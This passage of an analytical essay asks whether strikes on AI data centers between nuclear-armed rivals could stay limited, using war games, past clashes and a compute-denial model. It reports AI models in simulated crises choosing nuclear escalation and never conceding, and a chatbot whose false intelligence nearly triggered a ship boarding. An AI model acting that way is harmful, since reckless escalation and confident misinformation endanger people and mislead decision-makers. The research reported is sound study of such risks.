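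The location also differed, because Katunia shot down an aircraft deployed abroad. Lin-Greenberg notes that an attack on the homeland may provoke hatred as well as anger.

The teams that had lost a crew still tried to limit their retaliation. One planned to hit a single missile battery from friendly airspace, and another chose military hangars to reduce the risk of casualties. These plans resembled India's limited strikes of 7 May 2025. They make it more believable that a government would try to contain a conflict even after losing people, though the game ended before Katunia could respond.

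Restraint after a loss can also encourage attacks. In another of his games, Lin-Greenberg found that players might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expected little retaliation. He has since argued that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense, according to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*. Governments might likewise attack data centers more often if they saw them as safe targets because few people work there.

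### A secret way into the enemy's nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and more than half were senior professionals. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong neighbor. In one scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In the next, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

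The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a secret cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons for a while, and whether the team learned that the enemy had such a weapon against it.

No team used nuclear weapons during the uprising, and only 9 percent did after the invasion. But after the invasion, 85 percent launched air attacks, 37 percent invaded the enemy's territory in return, and 81 percent put their nuclear forces on alert. These results broadly agree with the case histories, in which governments have used more and more conventional force but no nuclear weapons.

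Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. Of the teams that had it and faced no such threat themselves, 21 percent used nuclear weapons after the invasion. The cyber weapon seems to have made players overconfident. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to attack the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on the cyber weapon, often in combination with air strikes or special forces. Just over 30 percent of the teams that did not have the weapon included it in their plans anyway.

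Players who feared for their own nuclear command were more cautious, and many said the threat made them less willing to use nuclear weapons. Some, however, planned to let lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch the weapons. This would make an enemy less confident of disarming these players, but it would also make an accidental launch more likely.

China reacted less cautiously to the Soviet threats of 1969, when it put its missiles on alert. A cyber threat described on a briefing slide is probably less frightening than bombers near the border, so the 1969 case may be the better guide to how a state would react to a missile strike.

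The overconfidence is a more direct warning for anyone planning to attack AI compute. During a missile strike, an attacker might use a cyberattack to disable a rival's warning or command systems and delay retaliation. Many players considered this kind of cyberattack less escalatory than other options, but the victim might see it as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

Nobody played the enemy in this game or in Lin-Greenberg's, so the results show how people say they would attack or retaliate, but not whether the other side would then stop. India's strikes of 7 May 2025 failed as a bounded strike because Pakistan did not stop. A proper test would need two teams, several rounds and an opening attack on a data center in one side's homeland.

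### Simulated crises between AI models

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), two sides responded to each other over many rounds, but the players were AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each round, both leaders chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

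At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games, and three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

The real clashes were very different, and Payne's rules explain part of the difference. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that backed down would therefore usually lose, whereas a real government can accept a small loss and carry on. In some of the instructions, Payne also told leaders that an opportunity might not come again.

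Models also differ from people. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. In an experiment he summarizes, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated US–China crisis to language models and national security experts, and the models were significantly more aggressive. The three models in Payne's games are no longer the most advanced, so his results may not even describe how current AI systems would behave.

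For these reasons, the games are very weak evidence about human leaders, though they illustrate how a limited attack can go wrong. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets in the disputed territory. Payne's rules included random accidents that could make an attack larger than the player intended, and one of these turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Because the rules generated the accident, it is not evidence of how likely such accidents are. But the opponent saw only the larger attack, much as Pakistan could not have known whether the drone that may have hit Kirana Hills was off course.

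It would also be useful to test whether deadlines affect people as they affected the models. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios. Still, MAIM would put governments under a similar kind of time pressure, which none of the five real clashes quite did.

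## Selection effects in clashes that stayed limited

Political leaders usually avoid attacks that they expect to escalate out of control, so the five main clashes may make fighting between nuclear-armed states look safer than it is. This would be a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the thing we want to measure also influences which cases we can observe. War games differ in that researchers decide which crisis the players face.

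Three selection effects could distort the record of limited clashes. Probably the most important is that leaders mostly launch attacks they expect to contain. In addition, a clash that grew into a full-scale war would no longer count as limited, and a large enough nuclear war might leave nobody to study it.

### How leaders choose their crises

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) starts from a dispute between two pairs of political scientists. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied 58 crises in which one state threatened a smaller one and a third state threatened to defend the smaller one, and found that the defender's threat worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed many of the same crises and accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. They excluded many cases because one side or the other did not seem to mean its threats, which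 led to the puzzling result that threats seemed to work less often when they were more believable.

Fearon's explanation is that a state that expects strong resistance usually doesn't start a crisis. If it does, it probably wants the prize badly and has already taken resistance into account, so even a sincere threat to resist is unlikely to stop it. In 1914 Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to fight, and Serbia's mobilization did not deter it. In 1903 Germany sent gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela, expecting the United States to stay out. When the United States massed warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that President Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war.

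Fearon was writing about threats to defend a third country, but his reasoning also applies to limited attacks. China in 1969 and Pakistan in 1999 expected a weak or slow response, so each could attack without wanting its objective very badly. A government that bombed a data center in a nuclear-armed rival's homeland would have to expect a strong response. If it attacked anyway, it would probably be more determined than the attackers in past clashes, and harder to stop.

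### Clashes that grow and wars that leave no historians

Because limited clashes stay limited by definition, it is more useful to count how many attacks by one nuclear-armed state on another have led to full-scale war. So far none has, so looking only at limited clashes has not left out any such wars.

Classing a clash as limited can hide smaller failures, though. China intended its ambush at Zhenbao to be brief, and India intended the same for its attacks in 2016, 2019 and on 7 May 2025. Only the 2016 clash ended after the first attack. For a planner asking whether a bounded strike would end as intended, these attacks count as one success and three failures, even though all four clashes stayed limited.

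Nuclear war could also hide evidence by killing the people who would study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur. Their examples are natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. Anyone alive to examine the record will find that no such disaster has wiped out life, however likely one was.

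The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He describes a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She can't learn from her catch whether the pond has fish shorter than six inches. But if she knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that it had no small fish. Thomas thinks survival is more like the second case, because people are more likely to be around if catastrophes are rare. In his model, survivors who look only at past disasters tend to underestimate the danger, but their survival is evidence of low risk, and the two effects cancel out.

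Thomas has the better argument, though the disagreement matters little for these clashes. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would have been a catastrophe, but many historians would have survived to record it.

Survival is still weak evidence when the record is short. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) imagines someone who in 1962 puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year. At that rate, the world had about a 54% chance of getting through the next 62 years without one. The surer the person was of the 1% estimate, the less those years should change it. Someone who thought the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 5% should lower the estimate to about 0.64%, while someone nearly certain of the 1% should lower it only to about 0.99%.

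### What five clashes can rule out

The same problem is worse with only five cases. Suppose that every clash has the same chance p of nuclear use, and that what happens in one clash does not affect the others. The chance that five in a row end without nuclear use is then (1 − p)⁵. To find the highest risk that is compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level, we set this chance equal to 5%:

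(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The record therefore cannot rule out a risk of nuclear use of up to about 45% per clash. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, since a much lower risk would fit the record better. Historians would need 59 clashes without nuclear use to rule out a risk above 5%, and 299 to rule out a risk above 1%. The calculation is the same for the risk of full-scale war, because none of the five clashes became one.

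Both assumptions are false. Three of the clashes were between India and Pakistan, and each influenced the next, so they were not independent. According to Sood, India's 2016 raids made retaliation the norm, and the 2019 air strike made it harder for any later government to hold back. Something particular to that rivalry may also have kept all three clashes limited, in which case they provide little more evidence than one clash would. If we count each pair of countries once, the upper limit rises to about 63%.

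The five clashes also carried different risks, since a brawl with clubs is much less likely to lead to nuclear war than missile attacks on air bases. The upper limit for their average risk is still 45%, but the risk in a single clash could have been far higher. If four clashes carried no risk, the record would be compatible with a 95% risk in the fifth. Nobody thinks the fighting of May 2025 was that dangerous, but the other four clashes do not show that its risk was lower.

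### A hundred imaginary strikes

Even a much longer record could mislead if leaders choose their strikes carefully. In an example with invented numbers, the leaders of nuclear-armed states consider 100 strikes. Twenty are fairly safe, and they launch all of them. The other 80 are dangerous, and they launch only two.

| | Considered | Risk of escalation | Launched | Escalations expected from those launched |
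|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer strikes | 20 | 2% | 20 | 0.4 |
| Dangerous strikes | 80 | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| All strikes | 100 | 24.4% on average | 22 | 1.0 |

Historians would see only the 22 strikes that leaders launched. On average, one of these would escalate, a rate of about 4.5%. The average risk across all the strikes leaders considered is about 24%, more than five times as high. There is also about a one-in-three chance that all 22 strikes would stay limited, in which case historians might see no sign of danger.

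The right figure for a new kind of strike depends on why leaders would launch it. If they can judge its danger as well as they judged that of earlier strikes, and would launch it only if it looked equally safe, 4.5% is about right. If they have no relevant experience, their approval is weak evidence that the strike is safe, and 24% is a better starting point. If they know it is dangerous but attack anyway because they fear losing something vital, the 30% figure for dangerous strikes applies.

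No nuclear power has bombed another's data center, so leaders have no experience of how the victim would react. MAIM also assumes that fear of a rival's AI would drive leaders to act. Both are reasons to use one of the higher figures. The real percentages are unknown, but the risk of a strike on AI compute is probably higher than the record of past clashes suggests.

### Can leaders tell which strikes are safe?

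The best reply to this argument is that leaders' ability to screen out dangerous strikes is encouraging. In the example, they reject 78 of the 80 dangerous strikes. If real leaders are that good at recognizing danger, their decision to launch a strike is evidence that it is safe. The clashes would then have stayed limited because leaders judged well, and leaders could use the same judgment when deciding whether to attack a data center.

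The five clashes are weak evidence of such judgment. With the invented numbers, the skilled leaders in the example would get through five strikes without escalation about 80% of the time, and leaders who picked their strikes at random would do so about 25% of the time. Five strikes without escalation therefore favor skill over chance by only about three to one.

The attackers at Zhenbao in 1969, at Kargil in 1999 and in May 2025 all misjudged how the other side would respond, and set off more fighting than they seem to have wanted. They were right that their attacks would not lead to nuclear war, so they may be able to recognize the most dangerous options. But keeping a strike limited depends on predicting the other side's response correctly.

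Surveys suggest that such overconfidence is common. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports tests of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. If officials judge military risks the same way, a president who is told there is only a 10% chance of retaliation should probably assume that the real chance is a good deal higher.

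But the officials were answering quick survey questions, mostly about current facts, and had much less reason to be careful than a cabinet deciding whether to go to war. More careful analysis may produce better judgments. The same article cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. The article also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. The tests did not include Chinese officials.

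There may also be a limit to how well anyone can predict escalation. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that researchers may learn to anticipate crises, but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which become wars. Leaders might do better because they have secret intelligence, but they still can't know what the leaders they attack are thinking, and those leaders may not have decided how to respond.

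### Strikes that leaders considered and rejected

Historians can partly correct for leaders' choices about when to attack by studying attacks that leaders considered but did not launch. India rejected at least two such attacks. In 2002, when its army was mobilized along the border, India considered attacking Pakistan but did not. According to Sood, Brajesh Mishra, the national security adviser at the time, later said there was "bound to be an all-out war" if India crossed the Line of Control or the border in Punjab.

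After the 2008 attack on Mumbai, Indian leaders considered striking the headquarters of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba at Muridke, or its camps in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. In *Insider account*, an extract from his 2016 book, Shivshankar Menon recalls that he argued for retaliation as India's foreign secretary but later came to think restraint was right, partly because an attack carried a "high probability of war".

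India later did much of what it had rejected in 2002 and 2008. Its soldiers crossed the Line of Control in 2016, and its air force hit Muridke in 2025. Neither attack led to all-out war, so Indian leaders may have overestimated the danger in the earlier crises. If leaders often reject strikes that would have stayed limited, the strikes they launch are not much safer than the ones they reject, and the selection effect is smaller than in the invented example.

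But the later attacks were not quite the same. In 2002 nearly a million soldiers faced each other across the border, while the 2016 raids involved only five small teams. By 2025 India also had better weapons. Even a strike with a 30% risk of escalation will usually stay limited, so one attack on Muridke isn't enough evidence that Menon was wrong about the risk in 2008.

Menon also had reasons other than the danger of war. He thought an attack would distract the world from Pakistan's role in the Mumbai killings, unite Pakistanis behind their army and weaken their new civilian government. The camps were tin sheds that the militants could easily rebuild, and the buildings at Muridke stood near hospitals and schools. A war would also have hurt India's economy during a global financial crisis. If leaders reject many strikes for reasons like these, not all of the rejected strikes are especially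 dangerous.

Attacks on nuclear sites are a closer parallel to attacks on AI compute, because both aim to stop a rival from gaining a powerful new capability. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. He also describes attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. In the 1980s Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India abandoned it at the last minute, partly for fear of international condemnation. Fuhrmann thinks the strike could well have led to war. The United States considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, but decided against it partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe.

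When the target already had nuclear weapons, governments almost always stopped at planning. Fuhrmann mentions American proposals to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the strike on China that the Soviet Union considered in 1969, and Libya's hope of bombing Israel's Dimona reactor in 1981. The one attack he lists was by Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons and fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991 but missed. No nuclear-armed state is confirmed to have deliberately attacked another's nuclear program, so there is no record of whether the type of strike most like an attack on AI compute would stay limited.

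It is less clear that fear of retaliation explains why governments hold back. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) compared strikes that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000, and found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attacks. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they would accept serious consequences to do so. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so retaliation was less frightening than it would be between the United States and China.

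This finding weakens the assumption that leaders launch only the safest strikes. If governments decide whether to strike mainly by how threatened they feel, they might launch a dangerous strike to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

Rejected strikes are also hard to study. Governments keep their plans secret, and officials who explain a decision years later have reason to make it sound wise. Researchers must decide whether a government was serious about attacking or had only drawn up a plan. Lebow and Stein disagreed with Huth and Russett over much the same question.

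### Near misses and accidents

In a list of outcomes, a crisis that ended well counts as a success even if it nearly ended badly. Studying near misses helps correct this. The 2019 crisis ended as a short clash with few deaths, but the reported missile threats suggest that it could easily have become much larger.

An online essay, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, tries to estimate the risk of nuclear war from near misses. It counts between 100 and 3,000 near misses for every real accident in other fields. The Cold War had several dozen nuclear near misses. If there were 40, and each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all of them was about 67%, so the world would not have needed extraordinary luck to survive.

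The estimate is very rough, because the ratio depends on what counts as a near miss, and nuclear crises may not resemble industrial accidents. Near misses can also be hard to interpret. If an officer stops a false alarm from leading to a missile launch, one person may see a system that nearly failed and another a system that worked.

Accidents have a different advantage as evidence, because no leader chose them. Fearon observes that historical cases rarely arise from anything like the random assignment that statistical models assume, but a missile that goes off course comes closer to it than a planned attack does. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan and hurt nobody. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. If General Chauhan is right about Kirana Hills, Pakistan also tolerated a stray drone near one of its most sensitive sites during a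 conflict.

These cases are evidence that a nuclear-armed state need not respond at once to an unexpected weapon on its territory, even when nobody judged beforehand that firing it would be safe. But Pakistan could accept that the BrahMos missile was launched by mistake, especially after India admitted it. A state whose data center was hit in a planned strike would not have that reason for restraint.

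## How a US–China strike on AI compute would differ

A planned attack by the United States or China on the other's AI compute would have little in common with the five main clashes. The stakes would be higher, the missiles might look like nuclear ones, the attacker would probably have to do much more damage, and there would be no stronger power to mediate. Each of these differences would make the fighting harder to contain. But the strike might kill few people and the attacker would take no territory, which would make it easier to contain. Uncertainty about what the rival is building could restrain an attacker or lead to a mistaken attack.

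### The stakes and the debate over MAIM

India fought at Kargil to recover mountain posts, and Pakistan stood to lose only a militant camp at Balakot. Supporters of MAIM think a lead in AI could be worth far more. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help, because a lead of a few months could then grow until no rival could catch up.

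Hendrycks and Khoja therefore regard an attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence as a possible act of war, and sabotage as self-defense. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND disagree, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The two governments would probably disagree in the same way after a real strike, with the attacker believing it had defended itself and the victim believing its rival had bombed it for doing research.

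It is far from certain that winning the AI race would bring lasting dominance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and that this might not always work. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and estimates that Chinese models are two to three months behind American ones. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal the leading models if it wanted to, and could probably protect its nuclear forces from AI-enabled attacks.

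If leaders shared these doubts, they could more easily accept losing a data center, but they would also have little reason to bomb one. A strike becomes likely only when at least one government believes the stakes are enormous. The doubts are therefore a better reason to think a strike won't happen than to think it would stay limited.

A better argument that a strike could be contained is that a leading country that lost its data centers would still be a great power, even though it would lose its chance at dominance. Delaney thinks the United States could achieve most of its aims if both countries survived as great powers, and that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. He also expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI. The United States would find it much easier to stop fighting if both countries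 slowed down. He expects the United States would escalate if China bombed American data centers while expanding its own.

The United States could also try to rule out this kind of settlement in advance by committing to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, a strategy Wildeford and Delaney describe. The commitment might deter China, but if deterrence failed, the president would have to choose between a larger war and a public retreat. On balance, the stakes make a strike harder to contain, though less so if the attacker offers to slow its own AI development too.

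### Missiles that could carry nuclear warheads

A Chinese attack on a data center in Texas would have to cross the Pacific, which an intercontinental missile could do in about half an hour. However, China developed the two missiles that Delaney discusses, the DF-5B and DF-41, to carry nuclear warheads. American satellites would detect the launch but not the type of warhead.

The risk that a conventional missile will be mistaken for a nuclear one predates AI. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some submarine-launched Trident missiles. Congress declined to fund the plan, partly because Russia might make this mistake. Vladimir Putin warned that year that launching such a missile could provoke a full-scale nuclear response.

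The United States has more options than China. In June 2025, it bombed Iranian nuclear sites with B-2 bombers that flew from Missouri, and its submarines carry conventional cruise missiles. But the B-2 can also carry nuclear bombs, so a Chinese commander who detected one over Inner Mongolia would also be unsure whether the attack was nuclear. China could avoid using intercontinental missiles by smuggling drones close to the target, as Ukraine did in Russia in 2025. The United States would be less likely to mistake a drone strike for a nuclear attack, but the strike would be hard to repeat once American police and customs officers knew what to look for.

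An optimist could reply that the victim can wait to see whether the warheads are nuclear. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, so either could absorb a few explosions and still retaliate. A handful of missiles would also be far too few to destroy either country's nuclear forces. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons in May 2025 under worse conditions, when India fired missiles that arrived within minutes and that Pakistan believes can carry nuclear warheads.

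This reply is good for a small attack, but weaker for an attack with dozens of missiles or on a site near nuclear forces. Remote locations generally help, but they could be a problem here because they can also host nuclear forces. Cheyenne, Wyoming, has both large data centers and a base that operates intercontinental missiles. China has built both data centers and missile silos in its thinly populated north and west.

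Uncertainty about whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead therefore makes a clash harder to contain, although an immediate nuclear launch is probably not the most likely result. The victim might instead put its nuclear forces on higher alert, as China did in 1969. Its rival could then see those preparations and fear that it is about to be attacked.

### A model of how much an attacker would have to destroy

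Unlike India in May 2025, an attacker trying to stop a rival's AI project would need to do lasting damage. A compute-denial model of the United States and China estimates how much time different attacks would gain. It works in four steps:

1. It sets a target, which is the amount of *effective compute* a country needs to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. Effective compute counts both the chips and how efficiently algorithms use them. If researchers find a way to get the same result with half the computing, effective compute doubles.
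2. It forecasts how much compute each country will have and how that compute will be spread among sites. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute but has only 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the model assumes that it will lose some of its access to American chips.
3. It forecasts progress in algorithms, which speeds up as compute grows, because researchers can run more experiments and AI systems can do more of the research.
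4. It removes some compute, or some chip production, and recalculates when the country reaches the milestone. The difference between the two dates is the delay.

The model varies the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip factories, whether it strikes once or repeatedly, and whether the victim responds by giving its surviving compute to its leading AI company.

| Attack | Result in the model |
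|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing compute once | Very little delay |
| Destroy the leading chip factories | Nearly ten times the greatest delay from hitting data centers, but only if the attack comes early |
| Destroy existing compute and chip factories together | Not much more delay at best, but the attack stays useful until later |
| Do both, then destroy 90% of new compute every month | Much more delay than from one-time attacks |

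The first result may seem surprising, but it follows from how quickly countries are adding compute. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and triples its total every year. Without an attack, it would have 300 units after one year and 900 after two. Now suppose an attack destroys 90 of the original 100 units, but the country still adds the 200 units it had planned for the first year and the 600 for the second. It then has 210 units after one year and 810 after two, which puts it only about a month behind schedule. (The example ignores the research it could not do in the meantime.)

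Destroying chip factories works better because it prevents future compute from being built. There are few leading factories, and losing them would probably cut future supply by more than 90 percent for years. But a country close to superintelligence already has most of the chips it needs.

The victim can also recover by reallocating its surviving compute. In one version of the model, the government gives nine-tenths of it to the leading company, which uses that entire share for AI research. This nearly cancels out the effect of the combined attack on data centers and chip factories. After an attack on chip factories alone, the leading company could end up with more compute for research than it would otherwise have had.

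Based on the model, attacks would probably cause a delay of roughly one to five years. In scenarios where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was never more than three years. A delay of several years would require hitting several dozen sites, some of which might need more than one missile.

These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the victim keeps building on schedule whatever the cost, but investors and insurers might abandon a country whose data centers were under attack. It covers only attacks on compute, not the bombing of power stations or the killing of researchers. It also assumes that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. If algorithms improved more slowly, physical compute would matter more and strikes would cause longer delays. The model estimates how much time an attack would gain, but not the chance of war.

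China would have more sites to hit than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to strike far from home. To cut off American chip supplies, it would also have to attack factories in Taiwan, which could start a war there and reduce its own access to chips. American strikes on China might miss some Chinese AI projects. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in third countries. Washington could try to shut off that access without a military strike by putting pressure on the host governments.

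### Too small to matter or too large to contain

Bombing one or two AI data centers might look limited, but in the model it would gain little time. An attack big enough to gain years would hit dozens of sites, and the country attacked would have good reason to see it as the start of a full-scale war.

David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in MIRI's essay on refining MAIM, though without a quantitative model. He argues that sabotage would probably only delay a determined rival, because developers can restart an interrupted training run and attackers would struggle to reach all the hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept making progress. A state that wanted to put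 more pressure on its rival might therefore threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of escalation.

The RAND researchers doubt that even a believable threat of attack would persuade a country to stop its AI project. A country that stops loses the project, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope the attack never comes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a rival. The rival might avoid the most dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems run AI research on their own, if those were the most likely to provoke sabotage. It might also have to divert money from research to protecting its data centers. They expect MAIM to be temporary, and hope it will hold off dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on a system of inspections.

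If a few years are enough time to negotiate, the delays in the model look more useful, but missile strikes would be a poor way to gain them. The victim would probably move its AI projects into protected sites under military control and be less willing to admit inspectors. It would also have much less reason to trust the attacker in negotiations.

A small strike could still work as a warning and form one step in the gradual escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja favor. Damaging a single data center might persuade a rival to negotiate even if it caused a delay of only a few weeks. Such a strike would be more like India's attack of 7 May 2025, which was meant to punish and warn. But Pakistan kept fighting after that attack, and India had not asked it to give up anything as valuable as a lead in AI.

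Attacks on chip factories gain the most time when they come early, but leaders then have the least evidence that a rival's AI is dangerous. Abecassis suggests drawing red lines earlier, for example around advanced chip production or the assembly of enough compute to train frontier models. Other governments could monitor these more easily than research inside a company, and would have more time to respond. But such limits would also delay many benefits of advanced AI, so governments may refuse them until the danger is obvious.

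### Compute that the economy and armed forces share

Many of the computers that could help build superintelligence also do ordinary work. The compute-denial model assumes that the leading AI company uses 37 percent of its most advanced compute to serve customers. An attack on those machines would interrupt businesses and public services, as the 2026 attacks on Amazon and Yandex did.

The armed forces are customers too. In January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan for an "AI-first" military that would use AI in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks (Schuler 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). If a Chinese missile destroyed computers that American commanders used for intelligence, the commanders might think China was trying to blind them before a larger attack. Classified work may run on separate systems,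 but Chinese planners could not easily tell which buildings were safe to hit.

Delaney suggests building AI data centers in remote places, away from important civilian and military infrastructure. This would make a limited strike easier to contain than one on compute shared with other services, but only if companies and governments did it before a crisis. Separate sites cost money, though, and a government might prefer to keep its AI projects mixed with other services so that a rival would hesitate to bomb them.

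### Uncertainty about what a rival is building

India could photograph the camp at Balakot before bombing it, but satellite images of a large data center can't show whether the models inside are close to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney consider this one of the main differences from nuclear deterrence, in which a state can usually see an attack coming and tell who launched it. Abecassis adds that even AI developers struggle to predict what their next models will be able to do, and that models can gain abilities after training.

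RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which China had a crash program to build AGI and an American company wanted government support. Participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timeline and the company's request were true. A president considering a strike would have to judge similar claims, and some of the advice might come from companies that stood to gain.

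Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause early or mistaken attacks, but they argue that any race to superintelligence would carry this danger, with or without MAIM. They also think that, under most forecasts, rivals would have months or years to notice an intelligence recursion. They propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to know that its rival has crossed a red line before it can threaten to respond, and it needs the inspections to find out.

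Uncertainty could also prevent a strike, since leaders who doubt that a project is dangerous have good reason to wait. But if they attacked anyway and the project was not dangerous, the victim would know this. It would see the strike as unprovoked and the attacker's explanation as an excuse.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this that September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler's summary of their story, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the evidence more closely.

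They found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked it about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and it had combined public information with classified signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the claim look more reliable than it was. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

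One of CNN's four unnamed sources said the report had "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) suggests that the incident could have led to human extinction. That is a stretch, because although boarding a merchant ship would have caused a serious dispute, China could have protested or imposed penalties without using force. The incident shows that a false claim about a rival's weapons can bring American forces close to acting against China, but not how China would have responded.

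The incident also offers some reassurance, because people checked the evidence and stopped the operation. They would probably check more carefully before bombing a data center. But nobody could test a claim about a secret AI project as directly as a claim about cargo, which a boarding party can check by opening the containers. A president who feared that the rival was weeks from superintelligence might also feel there was no time to try.

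AI could make leaders trust information too much or too little. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that it may give them false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that simple AI tools were helping hostile actors undermine leaders' trust in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). False confidence could cause a mistaken strike, and distrust could prolong the fighting afterwards if the victim dismissed a genuine message that the attack was over.

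### What Stokes recommended

Stokes's report addresses how the United States should prepare for such decisions. It assumes, but does not predict, that AGI is imminent or already exists. The published summary makes nine recommendations. One is to run an exercise on when and how Washington might try to keep China from developing AGI. Others are to find better ways of tracking progress toward AGI, prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first, and put AGI on the agenda for talks with China.

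Some press accounts made this sound like a call to attack. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributes the advice in its headline to a former Obama administration official. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a call for drills covering responses up to military strikes, which is closer to the summary.

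Stokes himself discusses attacks on data centers. Wilkins quotes him as writing that conventional munitions could destroy them and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also reportedly wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in US–China relations. In a South China Morning Post story quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he says American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such extreme measures. He therefore treats strikes as an option to study. But the summary recommends an exercise, which could just as well persuade officials that a strike would be a mistake.

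In May 2026, Stokes also argued, with Remler, that talks with China about military AI would reduce the risk of a conflict between the superpowers (Stokes and Remler 2026).

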